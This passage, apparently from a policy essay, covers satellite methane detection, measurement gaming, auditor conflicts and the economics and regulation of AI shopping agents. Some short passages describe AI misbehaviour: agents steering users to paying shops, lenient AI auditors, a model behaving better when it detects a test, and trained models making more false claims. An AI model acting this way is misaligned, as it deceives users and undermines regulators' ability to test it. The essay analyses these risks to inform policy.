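MARS first finds regions with unusually high methane using satellites that cover much of the globe every day, according to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*. It then searches sharper images of those regions for individual facilities. Analysts compare each plume with the wind direction, maps of wells and pipelines, and earlier images of the same spot.

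Tracing a methane plume to its source works well for an isolated gas plant in a desert, but not in a crowded area. *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021), an earlier satellite survey, did not assign plumes over cities such as Karachi and Delhi to a particular industry, because landfills, gas networks or coal stockpiles could have produced them.

The Super Emitter Program in the United States shows what naming a leak's owner involves. Certified outside groups report leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour and must, if they can, name the owner of any oil or gas facility within 50 metres. According to the EPA, the owner then has 15 days to investigate and report back, and can also claim that the notice contains a demonstrable error. The 50-metre standard is demanding because the instrument behind most of the leaks that Růžička and colleagues' system helped to confirm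 has pixels 60 metres wide, so its images alone can't separate two companies' wells that stand side by side. Telling them apart would require a sharper sensor or a visit to the site.

### Working out the bill

*Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately methane emissions can be estimated from satellite data. In the Arizona desert in autumn 2022, researchers released metered amounts of methane, or none, as satellites passed overhead. Six teams then estimated the amounts without knowing how much had been released. The teams correctly detected methane 46 times, missed it 41 times and never reported methane that wasn't there. Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because the largest release was 1.6 tonnes an hour and the least sensitive satellites need roughly 1 to 5 tonnes an hour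 to detect methane.

Only 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the true amount. Even in those cases, a leak estimated at 1 tonne an hour could actually be anywhere from 0.67 to 2 tonnes an hour. The conditions were also unusually easy, because the ground was bare and the teams knew the location in advance.

Sensors closer to the ground can detect much smaller leaks. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial systems in France, and all seven drone and ground systems detected leaks of less than half a kilogram an hour. They were worse at estimating the size of a leak, and tended to underestimate it. The worst system's estimates rose by only 0.09 kilograms for every extra kilogram released.

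A tax can tolerate random errors if measurements are frequent, because overcharges and undercharges roughly cancel out and the company still pays about the right amount for each extra tonne. Consistent underestimates do more damage. A sensor that always reads half the true amount halves the tax, unless the regulator knows about the error and corrects for it.

A larger problem is that a satellite measures how fast gas is escaping at one moment, while the tax depends on the total released. Suppose clear images of a site show no leak on 1 June, a leak of 1 tonne an hour on 11 June, and no leak on 21 June. The leak could have lasted an hour or almost 20 days, releasing between 1 tonne and nearly 480. At $1,500 a tonne, the rate Congress set in 2022 for a planned American methane charge, the bill would be between $1,500 and nearly $720,000.

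The regulator could assume that a leak lasted as long as possible unless the company's sensors show it was shorter. Careful companies would then have a reason to install good sensors, and the regulator wouldn't have to monitor every site itself. But this would work only if the regulator could trust the companies' records.

### Five thousand alerts

MARS's results show that detection achieves little when nobody has to act on it. The table combines figures from The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions*, a press release from UNEP (2026), and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

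| | 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent since the start | over 3,500 | over 5,000 | – |
| Share answered | 12% | 13% | – |
| Sources confirmed as fixed | 25 | over 40 | 46 |

UNEP counts an alert as answered when someone investigates and sends back information, even if the leak isn't repaired. Some companies may have fixed leaks without telling UNEP, and one source can set off several alerts, so the true repair rate is probably higher than 46 in 5,000. But even a rate several times higher would still be low.

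The repairs are often simple. In Oman, the operator fixed a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of an alert, and in Libya the operator only had to relight a flare that the wind had blown out. But by July 2026, the sources that had been fixed with MARS's help had emitted an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane in total. That is about 1% of the 124 million tonnes that oil, gas and coal operations release in a year, according to IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*.

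Martin Krause, a UNEP climate official, concludes that "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them". He is right about the largest leaks, but satellites still miss small ones, which can add up. As with the two factories on the lake, better detection is a strong deterrent only if a penalty follows, and MARS can't fine anyone.

Methane alerts have some effect even without penalties. Only 1% were answered in 2024, but ten countries now answer at least 80% of theirs. The United States answers about 2%, according to UNEP figures cited in *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*, by the campaign group Earthworks.

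American policy has been moving away from making polluters pay, and better satellites can't make up for that. EPA's *Waste Emissions Charge for Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems* (2024) set out how to collect the planned charge from sites that report large emissions. Congress overturned that rule in 2025 and postponed the charge until 2034. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer* states that the Super Emitter Program is on hold until January 2027, and Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports that the agency now intends to propose abolishing it. Scripps News' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) reports that in late October the government was preparing to loosen its limits on methane from drilling.

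### Who pays the auditor

A charge would close the response gap, but it would also give companies a reason to corrupt the measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the customer.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years and published the results in 2013. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

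Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. But honest readings became much more common once the auditors no longer depended on the plants for their fees, so their instruments were not the main problem.

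Replacing the auditors with AI would not remove this conflict of interest. If plants could choose among AI auditing services, they would prefer a lenient one, which would give the companies selling those services a reason to make them lenient. Random assignment and central payment would be just as useful for AI auditors as they were for human ones.

### Days without a monitor

Companies and cities may also behave well only while someone is measuring. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. In a 2021 paper, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare pollution near these monitors on days with and without sampling. He found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on sampling days.

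The average gap is small, but it is hard to explain unless people were responding to the sampling schedule. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and the sampling day moves through the week, so neither weather nor quiet Sundays can be the cause. The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that some local governments helped reduce pollution on those days.

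Companies can also predict when methane satellites are unlikely to detect a release. The satellites' orbits are public, and most of their instruments need sunlight, so a company that has to release gas during maintenance could do it at night.

Continuous monitoring would make such timing pointless and would also show how long each leak lasted. But continuous sensors can still give false readings. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to make the air look cleaner, and a court later jailed them. AI could help catch this kind of fraud by flagging readings that are suspiciously steady or that differ from those of neighbouring sensors and satellites. However, a company could also use AI to invent more convincing readings, so regulators would still need to make surprise visits with their own instruments.

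Continuous monitoring also needs to be paired with a price on emissions. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Anant Sudarshan later ran an experiment in the Gujarati city of Surat with about 300 plants, all with continuous particulate monitors. Some plants had to hold a tradable permit for every unit they emitted, and the others stayed under the old rules. The plants that needed permits emitted 20% to 30% less. The monitors were ordinary electronics, so governments don't need better AI to charge for this kind of pollution.

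### Harms that leave no physical trace

Sherwin and colleagues could check the satellites' measurements because they knew how much gas had left the pipe. Methane is also unusually easy to price because it mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne does about the same damage wherever it escapes.

Noise is a harder case because even an accurate measurement of the sound leaves the harm uncertain. Microphones can measure noise, and Paris has tested roadside devices that pick out a loud vehicle and photograph its number plate. But the same 80 decibels may ruin one person's sleep and not bother the neighbour.

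Even the amount of manipulation is uncertain, because nobody can produce a known quantity of it to check a detector against. Experiments like Cheng and colleagues' can show that a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to apologise on average, but not which users would have apologised otherwise. A regulator could perhaps charge AI companies based on their models' average effects in such experiments, much as governments test a sample car instead of monitoring every car on the road.

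Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by programming its diesel cars to detect when they were being tested and clean their exhaust properly only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with a portable meter. An AI model might also behave better when it recognises a test, but regulators have no comparable instrument for measuring manipulation. They could examine real conversations, but this would reduce users' privacy, and they would still have to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

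Lost trust is even harder to charge for. Surveys can show that people trust the news less than they did, but the cause might be fake videos, politicians, bad journalism or all three. Analysts can trace a methane plume to a pipe, but they have no similar way to divide a fall in trust among thousands of companies and users.

A small rise in the risk of a catastrophe may have no measurable effect until the catastrophe happens. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof company, releasing a model carried a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the right charge was $10 billion. If the chance were 0.1%, the right charge would be $1 billion. Past releases would hardly help a regulator tell which charge is right. A hundred such releases would all pass safely about 37% of the time if the risk were 1% each, and 90% of the time if it were 0.1%. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence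 for the lower figure, and the regulator would have to allow a hundred risky releases to get it.

An AI system could estimate the risk, as a panel of experts could, but there would be no measured release to check the estimate against. A company facing a bill of $10 billion could pay for a rival estimate of $1 billion, and a court would struggle to choose between them. Charging for something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, would avoid that dispute but tax a careful company as heavily as a careless one. Requiring precautions is more practical. An auditor can check whether a company tested its model and protected it from theft, even if nobody knows how much either step reduced the risk.

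## Who would adopt these systems, and who would control them?

The people who build, pay for and run the systems described so far have incentives of their own. For example, a methane detector does little good if the company with the leak can choose one that under-reports emissions.

### The circularity objection

One objection therefore applies to all the proposals:

1. The company that supplies an AI system decides what the system does.
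2. Competition pushes the company towards whatever earns the most money.
3. Where incentives are flawed, whatever earns the most money harms users or outsiders.
4. AI systems will therefore do the same harm, and nobody can rely on them to correct the incentives.

Companies do decide most of what their systems do, and their mistakes can make matters worse. The models in "Moloch's Bargain" made more false claims after training, despite instructions to stay truthful. But the conclusion follows only if the supplier profits from the flaw its system is meant to correct. The UN, for example, earns nothing when its software misses a leak, whereas an oil company can save money by ignoring one.

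The objection is strongest when a supplier can make money by abusing its users' trust. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 50 purchases a year for each user, and shops pay the company $2 for each purchase the agent steers to them. If the agent steers all 50, and each costs the user $3 more than the best alternative, the company earns $100 a year per user and the user loses $150. Whether the company profits overall depends on how many users leave as a result and how much it loses for each one.

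| What the user pays | Company's yearly income per user if loyal | If it steers | Share of users who must leave before steering loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 a year | $300 | $400 | 25% |
| $60 a year | $60 | $160 | 62.5% |
| Nothing | $0 | $100 | No share is large enough |

The free agent is the worst case because its supplier has no honest income to lose.

Users also won't leave because of steering they don't notice, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice that they got worse prices. A consumer group could help by sending the same shopping list to ten agents and publishing what each one paid, provided the agents couldn't tell the test from an ordinary order. If users could then switch without losing their history and settings, the objection would be much weaker.

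It is also weaker when a public body pays, since a city that buys agents for its residents needn't accept commissions from shops. But public bodies have interests too. A city that wants a new factory might prefer agents that accept low settlements from the developer, so residents would need some say over the contract for the agents.

### Who supplies the agents

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by the economist Peyman Shahidi and four colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of supplier. Independent companies supply "bring-your-own" agents, which carry a user's preferences from site to site and can compare shops. Platforms supply "bowling-shoe" agents, named after the shoes that bowling alleys provide to customers. These are easy to use and have better access to the platform's data, but they may favour the platform's interests and make it harder for users to leave.

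Human agents often charge a percentage of the sale. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less power over prices, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Prices could still be high if agents performed better with more computing power, but the benefit of extra computing probably shrinks at some point. Agents might become free and supported by advertising, like search engines, or come bundled with phones or deliveries. Companies could also offer a limited free version alongside a paid one, or charge a subscription plus a usage fee. Many people could therefore end up with the free agent in the table's last row.

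Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how much they use their phones, and phone companies profit from the mistake. A loyal agent that knew its owner's habits could choose a better contract and ignore the advertising, though companies might respond by making their prices harder to compare. One of the chapter's five economists works for Amazon, which has its own shopping agent, but the chapter openly discusses the risk that platforms will steer users.

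Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, expects advertising to change in one of two ways. Companies might pay for preferred access to agents, regardless of what the agents' owners want. Or agents might ignore such offers, leading companies to spend the money on better products instead. Which happens depends largely on whether the agents' suppliers are allowed to accept the payments.

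Even loyal agents can harm other people through congestion. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one job each. If everyone applies for ten jobs, each employer gets 100 applications on average, which take about eight hours to read at five minutes each. If agents apply for every job on everyone's behalf, each employer gets 1,000 applications and needs about 83 hours to read them. There are still only 100 jobs, but anyone who sends fewer applications than the others falls behind.

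A charge for each application would work like a Pigouvian tax. Shahidi and colleagues give the similar example of Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and lets them charge AI agents for reading their pages. A limit of ten applications per person would protect employers without making poor applicants pay, but someone would have to stop people from applying under multiple identities.

### Shops that turn agents away

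An independent agent is useful only on sites that let it in. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user, and won a temporary ban in March 2026, which a federal appeals court lifted in August. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the user's own computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws it had relied on.

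MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought the ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the case continues, and Amazon can still set terms of use for its site. The court's reasoning may not protect an agent that visits shops directly from its supplier's servers.

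Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched 12 days earlier, and the next day it filed a revised complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

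Shops have good reason to want to know when they are dealing with software, and to worry about stolen passwords. The complaint about personalisation is weaker. Ignoring a customer's history could make suggestions worse, but it could also spare the customer suggestions that mainly benefit Amazon. Goswami (2026) points out in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that retailers like Amazon want to keep shoppers' attention so they can sell it to advertisers and suggest further purchases. Meta also depends on advertising, so its agent isn't obviously more loyal to shoppers.

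Other companies have allowed agents. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, accepted Muse. According to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), Walmart announced in October that it would allow outside agents that follow its rules. Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account and a spending limit that the customer sets. Neither Amazon nor Walmart has yet shown that shoppers are ready to let an agent pay.

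If the largest platforms admit only their own agents, users can't compare or switch, and the circularity objection becomes much stronger. Rothschild warns that platforms could preserve their power by restricting how agents communicate, even after the technology makes communication almost free. Platforms reply that outside agents profit from product data without helping to pay for it. A reasonable compromise would require large platforms to admit agents that identify themselves, meet security standards and pay for the traffic they cause.

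### Whose agent is it?

Identity matters even more when agents collect money. In the earlier example, 30 households each charged 10 cents to let a truck use their street. Someone who registered five fake households would collect an extra 50 cents per truck.

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many agents that appear to belong to different people. One defence is to check that each agent belongs to a different person, for example by scanning the owner's iris, but this would work only if most people agreed to be checked.

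Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that markets have always needed institutions that hold participants accountable. The ancient Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its people partly to tax them, and American companies must register with a state before they can sue in its courts. AI agents have no equivalent yet, and Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make them accountable.

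- **Register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does.** The difficulty is that courts seldom hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. If an owner tells an agent to "make $1 million", it is unclear which actions the owner has authorised.
- **Make the agent a legal person, as a corporation is.** Others could then sue the agent itself, and a court could seize its assets. But an owner could give it very few, which would make it judgment-proof, and could start another agent after losing a case. The law would therefore need to require a large deposit or insurance.

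Courts and trading partners would also need records of what agents had done. A permanent record discourages cheating, but it might exclude an agent forever because of one accident, or send all the business to a few agents with long histories. If an owner can delete an agent and start again with a clean copy, the record should be attached to the owner.

Hadfield and Koh also think governments may have to license agents for work such as law or finance, much as they license people. A regulator can crash-test a car without knowing how it was made, but testing an AI model's answers isn't enough to understand it, and outsiders can't afford to rebuild a leading model. Regulators would therefore need access to training data and methods that companies now keep secret, and companies could still manipulate what they showed.

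### Why adoption will be slow

In his reply to Hadfield and Koh, Bryan lists five hurdles for an agent. Its owner must be able to explain the task, and the agent must actually try to do it. The plan must still work when other agents respond to it. People and other agents must supply the information it needs. Customers, partners and regulators must also allow it to act, and Amazon's block is an example of this hurdle. More capable models help mainly with the first two, so the rapid progress since Bryan wrote in 2025 has not removed the other three.

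Bryan compares agents with the technology available to a farmer in 1885. It was easy to foresee that an electric lamp would replace a gas lamp and a car would replace a horse. But the large gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which many farmers still didn't have thirty years later. Tractors needed new ploughs, dealers, mechanics, larger farms and places to store more grain. Similarly, an agent that negotiates deeper contracts with a car maker's suppliers won't achieve much until the company changes how it makes decisions.

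His argument is strongest against proposals that need many organisations to change at once. Analysts can use AI to find methane without oil companies' permission, and a platform can re-rank its own feed, but Krier's agents would need courts, companies and neighbours to accept them. Some harmful uses, such as sending a thousand job applications, need nobody's permission, so they may spread first.

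### Why the losers can't buy reform

Rulers who profit from a flawed incentive can block reform even when everyone could gain from it. The economist Daron Acemoglu explained why in a 2003 paper, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*. If Coasean bargaining worked in politics, the people harmed by a bad policy could pay their rulers to change it.

Suppose a ruler has a monopoly on importing sugar. It earns him $100 million a year and costs 10 million households $150 million, or $15 each. If each household paid him $12 a year to give up the monopoly, he would get $120 million and each household would save $3.

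But no court can force the ruler to keep his word. If he takes the $120 million and also keeps the monopoly, he makes $220 million that year. The households would then stop paying, and in each later year he would make $20 million less than if he had been honest. Cheating gains him $100 million at once, so he comes out ahead unless he expects to stay in power for more than five more years. If he gave up power as part of the deal, the new government could stop paying him.

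An AI system could calculate the $12, collect it from every household, and hold the money until the ruler had opened the market. But it couldn't stop him from closing the market again or sending soldiers to seize the money. Companies are easier to hold to an agreement as long as courts can enforce it, though a company powerful enough to write its own rules would pose the same problem.

AI might help by making it easier to organise many people who each have a little at stake. Few people would spend an evening campaigning against a sugar monopoly that costs them $15 a year, while the monopolist has $100 million at stake. An AI agent could read every proposed law, tell its owner how much the monopoly costs her and how her representative voted, and offer to join a campaign on her behalf for a few cents.

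But each household would benefit from a successful campaign even if it didn't contribute, so many would still leave it to others to contribute. The monopolist could buy agents too. AI would help most where decisions depend on votes, because better-informed voters can help remove a ruler who breaks a promise. Without real elections, the ruler could use the same technology to find and arrest the organisers.

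### If the economy needs people less

Even unelected rulers have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given people some influence over them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that AI could slowly remove this influence without any AI system seizing power. Companies would need fewer workers, and governments could tax AI companies instead of wages. Governments would then have less reason to listen to citizens, and companies could use their wealth to obtain laws that speed up the change. One of the paper's remedies is to tax the revenue AI generates and use the money to support people.

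This would weaken several of the proposals. Bargaining agents can only spend their owners' money or sell their owners' rights. People without wages would depend more on rights, such as a right to clean air, and the state decides what those rights are.

Governments also have reasons to look after people besides needing their labour. Democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's loss of dependence on taxes if they exist beforehand, though oil states still need people to staff their police and armies.

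In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider how closely markets run by AI agents should connect to the human economy. They call a set of such markets a "sandbox economy" and classify it by whether it emerges by accident or by design, and by how permeable its boundary with the human economy is, meaning how much events on one side affect the other. They expect a sandbox economy to emerge by accident, with a highly permeable boundary, unless somebody intervenes.

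AI agents could spread a crisis faster than people could stop it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Hadfield and Koh put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion. They warn that if many companies use copies of the same agent, the copies may all make the same mistake at once.

One safeguard would be to give agents a separate currency and have people supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because an agent that sells permission to drive down a street, for example, has to affect real trucks and bank accounts. Partial barriers are more practical, such as a daily limit on what an agent can spend or a delay before large payments become final. Walmart's spending limits are a small example of such a barrier.

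No single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. A bank that delays its agents' payments by a day may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if all banks would be safer if they all did. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Agents are meant to make such problems easier to solve, but people would have to solve this one before relying on them.

### The case for ordinary regulation first

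A law could bind all the banks at once. A law could also stop the shopping agent from steering users by forbidding its supplier to take money from shops. This would remove the $100 gain from steering in the earlier example, and users wouldn't need to detect steering themselves.

From the end of 2012, Britain required financial advisers, who had often earned commissions from the investments they recommended, to charge clients directly for investment advice. This removed a conflict of interest, but some people with small savings then found advice too expensive. A ban on commissions for AI agents might likewise end some free services, though a cheap public agent could fill the gap.

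Ordinary regulation also doesn't depend on the loyalty of AI companies, and governments have experience with it. The pollution market in Surat worked with ordinary monitors. The AI proposals need laws about identity, liability and access before they can work on a large scale, so writing those laws first would delay the proposals very little.

Defenders of AI bargaining and market intermediaries reply that regulation also centralises power. An agency that licenses AI agents can refuse a licence to a critic of the government. Large companies can afford the compliance costs and lobby for rules that keep out smaller rivals, so a law meant to limit concentrated power might increase it. The sugar monopolist shows the risk of assuming that the people who write the rules want to correct bad incentives.

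These are good reasons to be careful about which powers a law creates, but not to reject regulation in general. A ban on commissions leaves officials little to decide, and a duty to admit outside agents gives users more choice. Licensing every agent would give officials far more control, so licensing makes more sense for agents that could do serious damage, such as those that run power grids. A public register of agents could also be used to watch their owners. It would be less dangerous if it recorded only each agent's owner, not its purchases, and revealed the owner's name only under a court order.
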